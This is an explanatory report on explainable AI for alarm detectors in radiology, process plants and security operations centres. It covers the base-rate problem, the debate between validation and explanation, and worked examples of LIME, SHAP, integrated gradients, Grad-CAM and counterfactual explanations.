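# Explainable AI in medicine, industry and cybersecurity: what explanations offer the people who act on AI alarms

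## Why do people who act on AI alarms want explanations?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. This is hardest with deep neural networks. Training automatically adjusts a network's numerical weights until its outputs match known answers, and even the engineers who designed the network can't read reasons from the finished weights, which can number in the millions. The wish for reasons is older than these networks. In the early 1980s, computer scientists who wrote medical advice programs already held that a doctor should be able to question a program as she would a consulting colleague. Those programs followed rules that people had written down, so the rules, at least, could be looked up.

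Hospitals, industrial plants and security teams use neural networks and simpler statistical models as detectors, which flag a possible disease, fault or attack for a person to judge. This report calls that person the operator, whether they are a clinician, plant operator, inspector or security analyst. An operator has to respond to a flag, usually soon, but the flag alone gives them very little information on which to base a decision.

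### Three alarms

A radiologist reading a head CT scan that a detector has flagged for bleeding inside the skull must quickly decide whether the bleed is real and, if it is, alert the treating team. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled 45 studies and reports that hospitals using such detectors cut the time from a patient's arrival to a treatment decision from 92 minutes to 68. Detectors can also move suspicious scans up the reading queue, and *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites one deployment in which the median time to detect a bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19.

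A missed bleed can kill or disable the patient, while a false flag does far less harm. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* includes a study in which falsely flagged scans took a median of 1 minute 14 seconds longer to read. But radiologists lose that time repeatedly. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely using one commercial detector. Only 12 found its false alarms infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 22 thought the time they lost to false alarms outweighed the benefits.

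The control-room operator of a chemical plant gets a vaguer alarm. Many plants use an anomaly detector, which learns what normal operation looks like and flags departures from it, so the alarm means only that something is unusual. The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from an EU-funded research consortium, describes plants that run around the clock, with reactors and heat exchangers that all affect one another and sensors that report every few seconds or faster. The operator can let the process run, send someone to look, or slow or stop it. There may be days to decide if a bearing is worn, but only minutes if a reactor is overheating. An unnecessary stop wastes production, while letting a fault continue can wreck equipment or release something hazardous. Fraunhofer, the German applied-research organisation, says that when an alarm comes,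 industrial staff need to know what is happening, why, how uncertain the observation is, and how to react. An anomaly score alone partly covers what is happening, but not the cause, the uncertainty or the response.

A security analyst works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's networks and investigates alerts. An alert might report that an office computer has contacted a server known to control malware. The analyst must quickly decide whether to investigate the alert or close it. In a test described in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), twelve working analysts had roughly five minutes per case to assess real alerts from their own SOC. An analyst who investigates a false alarm wastes that time, but closing a real one may let an intruder stay. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening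 and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 IBM estimate that the average data breach costs 4.88 million dollars.

In all three jobs, then, a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. That is a good reason to set detectors to raise alarms readily, but doing so is one cause of the problems that follow.

### Why good detectors produce mostly false alarms

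Suppose a detector examines 1,000,000 network events in a day, of which 100 belong to attacks. It catches 99% of the attacks and misfires on only 0.1% of the harmless events. The day then looks like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,099 | 998,901 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 1,099 alarms, 99 are real, which is 9%. The detector is right about 99.9% of events and wrong about ten alarms in every eleven. Both figures are correct, and they answer different questions. Developers usually report how often the detector fires *given an attack*. The operator needs to know how often there is an attack *given that the detector fired*, and Bayes' theorem connects the two:

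P(attack | alarm) = *p s* / (*p s* + (1 − *p*) *f*)

Here *p* is the share of events that are attacks (the base rate), *s* is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless events on which it misfires. When *p* is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on *f*. In the example, raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% lifts that share only from 9.0% to 9.1%. To make half the alarms real, the developers would have to cut the misfire rate tenfold, to about 1 in 10,000.

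The SOC described in *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) monitors between 1 and 10 million connections daily, so a million events a day is a realistic assumption. Axelsson (1999) had already done the calculation in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, for a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving about ten records. If the detector caught every intrusive record, two thirds of alarms would be real with one misfire per 100,000 harmless records, but only about 2% with one per 1,000. Axelsson expected the security officer to learn to ignore all alarms if few were real, even when there was time to investigate every one.

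Measurements from a working SOC look worse than the textbook case. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts raised between 2018 and 2022 by the network monitor at an American supercomputing centre. The nine-person team faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, though an automatic system dealt with some of them in the later years. About 0.01% of the alerts were linked to a successful attack. The monitor used rules written by people, not machine learning, but the same arithmetic applies. Analysts adapt to such volumes in the way Axelsson feared. Ndichu and colleagues describe blanket suppression rules and skimming by severity score, and Yang and colleagues recall that security alerts went unheeded before the data breach at the retailer Target.

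The problem is milder in medicine because disease is more common among scanned patients than attacks are among network events. Alhasan and colleagues report that commercial bleed detectors have 89.9% sensitivity (the share of scans with bleeds that they flag) and 95.1% specificity (the share of healthy scans they leave unflagged). If 50 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, a detector with those figures flags about 45 of them and about 47 healthy scans. Roughly half of its flags are therefore false, even though its accuracy is respectable.

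### What an explanation is supposed to achieve

The most immediate use of an explanation is to help the operator dismiss false alarms. The radiologists whom Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed blamed many false flags on calcium deposits and on streaks that the scanner produces, and some asked for more precise marking of the suspicious spot. If the mark falls exactly on a recognizable calcium deposit, an experienced reader can dismiss the flag in seconds.

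An explanation succeeds here if it helps operators dismiss more false alarms without also dismissing more real ones. In the worked example, the odds that an alarm is real start at 99 to 1,000, or about 1 to 10. For an alarm to become more likely real than false, the operator has to see something about ten times as common among real alarms as among false ones. If an explanation led analysts to discard 80% of the false alarms and 5% of the real ones, about 294 alarms would remain, 94 of them real, and the real share would rise from 9% to 32%. That would greatly improve the analysts' working day, but they would have dismissed five real attacks. An explanation that looks equally convincing on real and false alarms leaves the share at 9%, even if people like it.

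For some alarms, an explanation of the detector's calculation is not enough. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed SOC staff, who commonly attributed most false positives to what researchers call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects an event that turns out to be harmless. For example, it may detect a sweep of the network that is the company's own scheduled security check. Yang and colleagues put 49% of their alerts in this class. Even a perfect explanation of the calculation would only confirm that the sweep took place. The analyst also needs information about the organisation. In a test by Moosmann and colleagues, the analysts who correctly explained an alert of this kind had used the company's database of machines and their roles.

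Once operators know that an alarm is real, they have to locate the problem. A plant alarm may be based on dozens of sensors, and someone has to find the pump that failed. At the supercomputing centre, the investigation after a successful attack took 53 days on average. An explanation helps if it leads people to the right component or computer sooner. Even an accurate explanation of the detector may not do this, because the detector may respond most strongly to a sensor downstream of the fault. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, makes the general point that an input's contribution to a model's output is not by itself a causal mechanism in the patient and does not identify a treatment that would work.

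Explanations can also help people check the model itself, rather than any one alarm. A detector can score well by relying on a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies the disease or fault in the training data but has nothing to do with it, such as a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes the hope that doctors could see from a highlighted image whether a model relies on the areas they would examine or on something irrelevant. Developers, or the hospital staff who choose the product, are often better placed to use this than the radiologist on a night shift. To succeed, the explanation would have to help them find such flaws before patients are harmed, more often than ordinary testing does, and without making them suspect sound models too often.

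*Explainable Machine Learning in Critical Decision Systems* (Wiggerthale and Reich, 2024) reviews how researchers use explanations and lists gaining knowledge as one use, alongside trust and improving models. A detector trained on years of sensor data may have picked up a warning sign that no engineer has noticed, and an explanation could reveal it. Such a discovery has to be tested outside the model, by checking whether failures become rarer when engineers act on the supposed sign, or whether clinicians who have studied the explanations diagnose better with the detector switched off.

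Finally, operators have to account for what they did. SOC analysts answer to customers, clinicians to patients and courts, and the EU's AI Act adds transparency duties for high-risk systems. In a survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, 21 of 65 radiologists felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the detector. Moosmann and colleagues found that analysts often judged alerts correctly without being able to justify their decisions. Their twelve analysts made 72 decisions on six cases and got 60 right, but gave a valid reason for only 22 of those 60. In a case about harmless traffic from software developers, eleven analysts judged correctly but only one could say why. In other cases, some answers just copied the name of the alert. The study is weak evidence about AI detectors in particular, because it covered only twelve people in one SOC and their alerts came from a standard set of rules. It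 does suggest a sensible standard, close to the one the researchers used to grade the answers. A good justification either shows that the operator understood the alarm or helps a colleague, so a printout that only repeats "suspicious activity" is not enough.

An explanation that serves one of these purposes may not serve another. A record written for an auditor may not help an analyst who has only five minutes, and a display that speeds up triage may be useless for finding a failed pump. It is therefore hard to judge whether a product explains its alarms until someone has specified who the explanation is for and which decision it should support.

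### The distinctions that matter

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* criticizes the field for continually producing methods without first defining what an explanation is or what properties it must have. Still, a few distinctions are in common use.

An explanation can be *local*, covering one output, or *global*, covering the whole model. A radiologist looking at a flagged scan wants to know why the model flagged it. A hospital that suspects the model relies on a spurious cue wants to know how the model behaves across thousands of scans, which a handful of local explanations may not reveal.

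Explanations also differ in where they come from. A person can follow the calculation of a readable model, such as a short decision tree, so it needs no separate explanation. For a model that nobody can read, developers add a post-hoc explanation, which a second procedure computes after training. This is often an attribution, a set of scores for how much each input (a pixel, a sensor, a log field) contributed to one output. Drawn over an image, the scores make a heat map. Other forms are the counterfactual, a small change to the input that would have changed the output, and the written rationale, an explanation in sentences that a language model produces. With any post-hoc explanation, either the detector or the procedure that explains it can be wrong while the other is right. The EXPLAIN Project warns that designers distinguish the two but operators often do not. Operators can then doubt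 a correct alarm because its explanation is poor, or trust a false alarm because its explanation looks good.

Most of the evidence depends on the distinction between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model computed, and plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. *The XAI alignment problem* (2023) takes both definitions from earlier work on language models and reports that plausibility is the most common measure in tests where people judge explanations. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Suppose a detector flags a scan because of a streak from the scanner. A heat map that highlights a likely site for a bleed is plausible but unfaithful, and it leads the radiologist into the error. A heat map that highlights the streak looks absurd, but it is faithful and lets her see the mistake. People who choose explanation methods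 by how sensible the heat maps look will therefore tend to discard the ones that expose mistakes. Only experiments on the models themselves can show whether the common methods are faithful, and asking users cannot replace them.

More trust in a detector is good only if that trust is warranted in the case at hand. Over-reliance means accepting the detector's output when it is wrong (psychologists call this tendency automation bias), and under-reliance means rejecting its output when it is right. An explanation that raises trust in every case reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. Operators need well-placed reliance, which means accepting the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones. The survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues suggests that practice can be far from this. Of the 65 radiologists, 33 trusted the detector when it agreed with their own reading and 2 trusted it when it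 did not, so if they act as they answered, the detector can hardly ever correct them.

An experiment can measure whether people's reliance on an AI is well placed, which a questionnaire cannot do. The 2026 editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends comparing people who see the AI's output with an explanation against people who see the same output without one (the AI-only condition). Without the AI-only group, a study that finds doctors do better with an explained detector may have measured only the benefit of the detector.

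### The case for testing instead of explaining

Some critics think the demand for explanations is a mistake, at least in medicine. The philosopher Alex London argued this in 2019, pointing out that doctors already use treatments they do not fully understand. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they still do not know for certain why lithium steadies mood. They were justified in using these drugs because they had evidence that the drugs work. Relying on a mistaken explanation has sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a reasonable theory held that removing as much tissue as possible would prevent breast cancer from returning, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that the theory was false.

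On this view, testing should also justify the use of a detector where causal knowledge is patchy. Under London's strict conditions, developers should test the system on several data sets from different settings, compare it with standard care in prospective trials, restrict it to the task they tested, and keep auditing it after installation. If a system meets these conditions, a general preference for less accurate models because people can understand them is, in London's words, a "lethal prejudice", since the lost accuracy means missed diagnoses.

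London also discusses an example that many people take as proof that doctors must be able to inspect a model. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. These patients died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who receive standard treatment, and that the danger lay in using it to decide who needs treatment, a purpose for which nobody had validated it.

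Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on health care, and two colleagues similarly concluded in 2021 that thorough validation is a more direct route to safe use than explanations of individual cases. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, her research also suggests that people perceive explainable AI as more trustworthy even when it is less accurate. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports a related objection from Babic and colleagues, who say post-hoc explanations give users "ersatz understanding", because the opaque model still makes the decision and people merely feel that they understand it.

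Much of this seems right, and a well-tested detector without explanations is plainly better than an untested one with them. But validation measures average performance, while the operator has to judge individual alarms. In the example above, flawless validation would establish that 9% of alarms are real, but that figure applies equally to all 1,099 alarms and gives the analyst no reason to doubt one more than another. Anything that helps the analyst decide which alarms to doubt has to vary from alarm to alarm.

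Defenders of validation can answer that the detector's own score also varies from alarm to alarm. Many detectors output a probability with each alarm, and if testing shows these probabilities to be accurate, operators can start with the highest. This takes less work than producing any explanation, so an explanation should help operators more to be worth including. It might do so by showing what triggered the alarm, which a probability doesn't. Operators could then apply knowledge the detector never had, such as that the machine doing the scanning belongs to the security team, or that technicians replaced the sensor yesterday.

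Validation is also easier in radiology than in a SOC or a control room. A large hospital network can collect thousands of confirmed bleeds, although Alhasan and colleagues found that detectors still lost 7 to 8% of their sensitivity between benchmark tests and real use. The supercomputing centre recorded 11 successful attacks in the four years of alerts that Yang and colleagues studied. A detector that had caught all 11 could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, be missing nearly a quarter of attacks, and attackers change their methods while those cases accumulate. Serious plant failures are also rare. London's standard therefore suits radiology much better than a SOC or a control room, which may never be able to meet it.

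The reply to London and Ghassemi works only if explanations are faithful enough, and differ enough between right and wrong alarms, for a person to notice the difference in the time available. If the heat map looks as reasonable over a fleck of calcium as over a real bleed, the radiologist again has only the system's average accuracy to go on.

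## How do methods that explain a finished model work?

A post-hoc method explains a trained detector without changing it. It either reruns the detector on altered versions of the input or reads numbers from inside it, then presents the results in a form a person can look at. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) sort the methods in roughly this way in *Too Much to Trust?*. Model-agnostic methods need only inputs and outputs, so a hospital can use them on a product whose maker keeps the internals secret. Model-specific methods need the network's weights and internal signals, but they usually require far fewer runs.

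Researchers have produced dozens of methods of both kinds. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) counted 101 uses of 33 methods in studies where clinicians assessed explanations of medical images. Grad-CAM (20 uses) and SHAP (9) were the most frequent.

A made-up security alert makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose a detector scores every login from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm at 0.50. One login follows a run of failed attempts and comes from a country where the user has never been before. The detector scores it at 0.90. An engineer then feeds in versions of the same login with one or both of these features removed:

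| | Usual country | New country |
|---|---|---|
| No failed logins | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Failed logins | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Neither feature comes close to raising the alarm alone. An analyst would most like to know that the detector responds to the two together.

### LIME: a simple model of the neighbourhood

A curve looks nearly straight if you zoom in far enough. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, applies this idea to detectors. A detector's overall behaviour may be hopelessly complicated, but for inputs very similar to the case in hand, a simple weighted sum may reproduce its scores quite well. LIME finds that weighted sum as follows:

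1. Divide the case into pieces that a person would recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of similar neighbouring pixels ("super-pixels") in an image.
2. Make several thousand copies, each with a random selection of the pieces removed. In an image, removing a patch means greying it out.
3. Run the detector on every copy and record its score.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
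5. Fit a linear model to the scores, so that errors on the heavily weighted copies count most, and keep only a handful of pieces.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the detector's score for the altered copy z, and g(z) is the simple model's score. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D measures how far the copy is from the original x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of pieces in the final list.

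The operator sees that list, with a positive or negative weight for each piece. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with what she knows about flu.

Developers can use the same lists to look for spurious cues. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen messages right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test messages had the same pattern, so the problem did not lower the measured accuracy.

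The login alert has only four possible versions, so LIME's result is easy to work out. If all four have equal weight, the best linear model gives failed logins 0.45 and the new country 0.35. If the weight instead halves with each feature removed, the figures become 0.53 and 0.43. The explanation changes only because the engineer chose different weights. The second model gives the alert a score of 0.84, while the detector gave it 0.90. No linear model could match all four of the detector's scores, because a linear model can only add separate effects together.

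LIME therefore depends on the detector being close to linear near the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation where it isn't, and they suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing the user the result. This is good advice, because users can't tell from a list of weights whether the fit is good.

LIME's explanations also depend on how the input is divided into pieces. In the LIME paper's example, a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Greying out patches can't reveal the reason, because the tint is everywhere. LIME would likewise miss a detector's reliance on the overall brightness of one hospital's X-rays. It also samples the altered copies at random, so two runs on the same case can produce different lists. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this uncertainty, which matters for whether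 explanations are faithful.

Most of the computing time goes to running the detector thousands of times. On a 2016 laptop, explaining one output took under 3 seconds for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 copies, and about 10 minutes for a large image network. Hardware has improved greatly since then, but the detector still has to run thousands of times.

### SHAP: dividing up the score

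In game theory, the Shapley value is a rule for dividing joint winnings among players who contributed unequally. The players join the game one at a time, and each receives the amount they add to the winnings. That amount depends on who joined earlier, so the rule averages it over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied the rule to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings to be divided.

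The login alert has two features and so two orders:

| Order | Rise from failed logins | Rise from new country |
|---|---|---|
| Failed logins first | 0.10 → 0.30, a rise of 0.20 | 0.30 → 0.90, a rise of 0.60 |
| New country first | 0.20 → 0.90, a rise of 0.70 | 0.10 → 0.20, a rise of 0.10 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Failed logins get 0.45 and the new country gets 0.35. Together they make up the whole rise of 0.80, from 0.10 with neither feature to 0.90 with both.

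With more features the principle is the same, and the general formula for the share of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every group S of features that doesn't contain *i*. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. The second bracket is how much the score v rises when *i* joins S. With two features, each group gets a weight of one half, as in the table.

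An operator usually sees the result as a row of bars. The first bar starts at a base value, here 0.10. Each bar shows how much one feature raises or lowers the total, and the last bar ends at the detector's actual score.

Much of SHAP's appeal comes from a theorem. Lundberg and Lee consider all methods that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, and they list three properties such a method should have. The numbers should sum exactly to the model's output. A feature missing from the input should get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number should not fall. Only the Shapley division has all three properties. LIME with its usual weights violates the first or the third, which is why it could put the alert at 0.84. But the theorem assumes that one number per feature is a sensible form for an explanation,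 and it can't justify that assumption.

Most detectors can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other records, runs the detector on many such mixtures and averages the scores. The base value is the average score when every feature comes from other records. The original definition uses values that fit the features still present, but it is much easier to draw them as if the features were independent. Oh (2026) notes in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* that this shortcut can create unrealistic combinations and force the model to extrapolate.

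In a chemical plant, for instance, the filled-in data could combine a pump at full speed with no flow through the pipe. The detector may have seen nothing like this in training, so its score for that combination means little, yet the score still goes into the average. Filling the gap with realistic values avoids such mixtures, but a sensor that the detector ignores can then receive a share of the score merely because its readings usually move with those of a sensor the detector uses.

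Computing SHAP exactly is expensive because the number of groups doubles with every added feature. Ten features have 1,024 groups, and 39 have about 550 billion. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which tries only a sample of the groups and fits a weighted linear model to the scores. This is LIME's procedure with one particular choice of weights. For a group of s features out of M, the weight is

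(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of different groups of that size. The formula gives most weight to the smallest and largest groups, and infinite weight to the empty and the complete group, which forces the numbers to add up to the full rise in the score.

TreeSHAP is a faster version of SHAP that uses the structure of decision-tree models, which are common in intrusion detection. Its running time still varies widely between tree models. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) explained predictions for 5,000 records of network traffic from smart devices, each with 39 features. This took 701 seconds for a random forest, which combines the votes of many separately built trees, and 1.5 seconds for XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

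Explaining a million events at the random forest's rate would take 39 hours, so an SOC with a million events a day could not keep up. Explaining only the 1,099 alarms in the earlier example would take about two and a half minutes. TreeSHAP is therefore fast enough with either model for an analyst working through a queue of alarms.

Choosing which events to explain saves less computing when a team also wants explanations of the attacks its detector missed, because nobody knows in advance which events those are. Tolay tested rules for making this choice on data with equal numbers of attacks and harmless events. Rules that covered about 90% of the missed attacks saved only 28 to 32% of the computing.

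### What a single score per feature hides

An analyst who reads "failed logins 0.45, new country 0.35" would probably conclude that each was quite suspicious and that the failed logins mattered somewhat more. A second detector could start at 0.10 and add 0.45 for failed logins and 0.35 for a new country. It would also score this login at 0.90, and SHAP would give it the same explanation.

The difference matters if the analyst learns that the user is on a business trip, which accounts for the country. Without the country feature, the first detector's score drops to 0.30, far below the alarm threshold, while the second detector's drops only to 0.55 and the alarm stands. The analyst can't tell from the SHAP scores which of these situations she is in.

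*Beyond feature attribution* (2026) describes the general problem with additive methods. They fold the effect of a combination of features into the scores of individual features, so users may think the model treated each feature independently. Oh tried to measure how often this matters, using eight real data sets and six kinds of model, and classified each feature by comparing its effect alone with its effect in the presence of the others. Among pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values, 45 to 57% fell into different classes. The exact share depends on the cutoffs between classes, but the problem clearly occurs in real data. In a model of medical insurance costs, for instance, smoking had a large effect of its own, but its interaction with the patient's other features pushed the prediction in opposite directions below and above a body-mass index of 30.

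An extension called SHAP interaction values gives combinations of features their own scores. For the login alert, it would give the analyst the breakdown they needed by splitting the rise of 0.80 into 0.20 for failed logins alone, 0.10 for the new country alone and 0.50 for the combination. The drawback is that 39 features form 741 pairs, and a display for someone with five minutes can show only a few of them.

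Oh points out that an interaction score can be the same when two features duplicate each other and when one switches the other off. Oh therefore labels each feature. Failed logins, for example, add 0.20 on their own and 0.70 once the new country is present, so they would be labelled "amplified". These labels seem easier to read than a table of pairs, but Oh tested whether they match the models' behaviour, not whether they help anyone.

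### Integrated gradients: adding up slopes

Neural networks allow a shortcut, because software can calculate the gradient, which is how steeply the output rises or falls as each input changes slightly. A single calculation gives the gradient for every pixel of an image, so an obvious way to explain a network's output is to highlight the pixels with the steepest slopes.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows with a small example why scoring an input by the slope of the output fails. A model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the slope is zero, so the method gives the input a score of zero, although the input is the only reason the output isn't 0. The same happens when a detector has reached its maximum score. If a bearing's temperature is far beyond the alarm limit, one degree more or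 less doesn't change the detector's score, so the method treats temperature as irrelevant.

Their method, integrated gradients, measures the slope all along the way and not just at the end. It starts from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a completely black image. It then moves in small equal steps from the baseline to the real input, calculates the gradient at each step, averages the results, and multiplies each input's average slope by the distance that the input has travelled:

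IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

F is the network, x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the network's outputs for the real input and the baseline. In practice, 20 to 300 steps bring the total within 5% of that difference, and developers can check the total and add steps if the error is larger.

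On an image, the operator sees which pixels raised or lowered the score. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The most influential pixels were concentrated in a few spots that appeared to be lesions. Pixels around the edges of these spots raised the score and pixels inside lowered it, which suggests that the network responds to the boundary of a lesion. In a chemistry network, the method gave several atoms in a molecule identical scores despite their different neighbours, which led the researchers to a mistake in how the network combined information about atoms and bonds.

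The choice of baseline can change the explanation completely. Because the formula multiplies by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), an input that equals its baseline always gets an attribution of zero, as every black pixel does with a black baseline. That may do little harm for a bleed on a CT scan, which shows up bright, but a collapsed lung appears as an unusually dark area on a chest X-ray, and a black baseline would hide much of the evidence for it. For a plant sensor in a pressurised system, zero pressure is hardly neutral, and a reading from normal operation would make more sense as a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that the network scores near zero and that contains no information. The result explains why the network's score differs from its score for the chosen baseline, so an operator who doesn't know the baseline can't interpret the result properly.

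Integrated gradients and SHAP can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. Suppose a production line runs at the speed of the slower of two machines, one of which can make 1 part per second and the other 3. With a baseline of zero for both machines, integrated gradients attributes the entire output to the slower machine, because it is the bottleneck at every step up from the baseline. SHAP attributes half to each machine. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. On the login alert, if the detector's score varied smoothly between the four values in the simplest way, the two methods would agree, and integrated gradients would hide the combination just as SHAP does.

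### Grad-CAM: a coarse map of where

Many image detectors are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to find patterns. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid showing where its pattern occurs. Filters in the early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger structures. The last convolutional layer contains the most meaningful patterns, but the grids shrink from layer to layer, so it records only roughly where those patterns are.

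Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, builds its heat map from that last layer. For each feature map, it calculates how strongly the score for a given finding would respond to changes in each cell, and averages over the grid to get a single weight:

wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here y is the score for the finding, Aᵏ is the k-th feature map, the indices i and j pick out a cell in its grid, and Z is the number of cells. Grad-CAM then adds the maps together according to their weights and sets any negative result to zero, an operation called ReLU:

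heat map = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ Aᵏ )

Suppose a network for head scans has one filter that responds to bright blobs, with a weight of 0.6, and another that responds to the edge of the skull, with a weight of −0.2. A cell where the blob filter outputs 2 and the skull filter outputs 1 scores 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, so it is highlighted. A cell with no blob and a skull output of 3 scores −0.6, which the software sets to zero. The software then stretches the grid to the size of the scan and overlays it in colour.

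In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 × 14 cells, so each cell would cover about 1.6 centimetres of a head scan 23 centimetres wide. Stretching the grid produces the smooth patches of colour that the radiologist sees, which look more precise than the grid is. The coarse grid is a serious limitation for the radiologists who wanted more exact marking so that they could dismiss false alarms. A fleck of calcium a few millimetres across and a small bleed beside it can easily fall in the same cell, and the colour of that cell can't show which of them triggered the alarm.

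A Grad-CAM map shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, it can highlight the cat as the basis for the label "tiger cat", but it can't show that the stripes mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues combined it with a finer-grained gradient method to bring out such details. Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero, which removes the areas that counted against the finding. A radiologist who doubts an alarm might particularly want to see those areas.

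However, Grad-CAM takes very little computation. It needs one run of the network and part of a backward pass, the calculation that produces the gradients. An older method, occlusion, covers one patch of the image at a time and reruns the network to see how far the score falls. The two methods gave very similar maps in the cat-and-dog example, but Grad-CAM needed a tiny fraction of the computation. Grad-CAM is fast because it approximates. It gives each feature map the same weight across the whole image and calculates that weight from gradients, which describe only the effects of small changes.

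The method works the same way on factory images. In *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing*, Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues (2026) used Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion on photographs of metal castings, and reported that the explanations matched physically recognisable defects. This match is evidence that the explanations are plausible to people, but not that they are faithful to how the model reached its decisions.

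### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that cancels the alarm

Attributions divide up the score the detector gave. A counterfactual describes a slightly different input that would have produced a different result. The login alert has two obvious counterfactuals. Without the failed logins the score would have been 0.20, and without the new country, 0.30. Either change cancels the alarm, so an analyst who sees both can tell that the alarm depended on the combination, which wasn't visible in the SHAP scores. An analyst who sees only one may easily mistake that feature for the whole reason.

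*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) sets the search up as an optimisation. Training adjusts a network's weights. To find a counterfactual, the same software keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input x′ until the output reaches a chosen target y′, while staying as close as possible to the original input x:

minimise λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises distance from the original. The program increases λ until the output is close enough to the target. To measure distance, the paper recommends

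d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is a measure of how much feature k typically varies. A change of ten units therefore counts for little in a feature that often varies by fifty. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squares, also tends to produce solutions that alter only one or two features, which people can take in more easily.

In one of the paper's examples, a network estimates diabetes risk from eight measurements, including age, number of pregnancies and body-mass index. The explanation for one woman is a single sentence: if her two-hour insulin level had been 154.3, her risk score would have been 0.51. She can understand this without knowing anything about networks. But like any explanation of a model, it does not guarantee that lowering her insulin would lower her risk.

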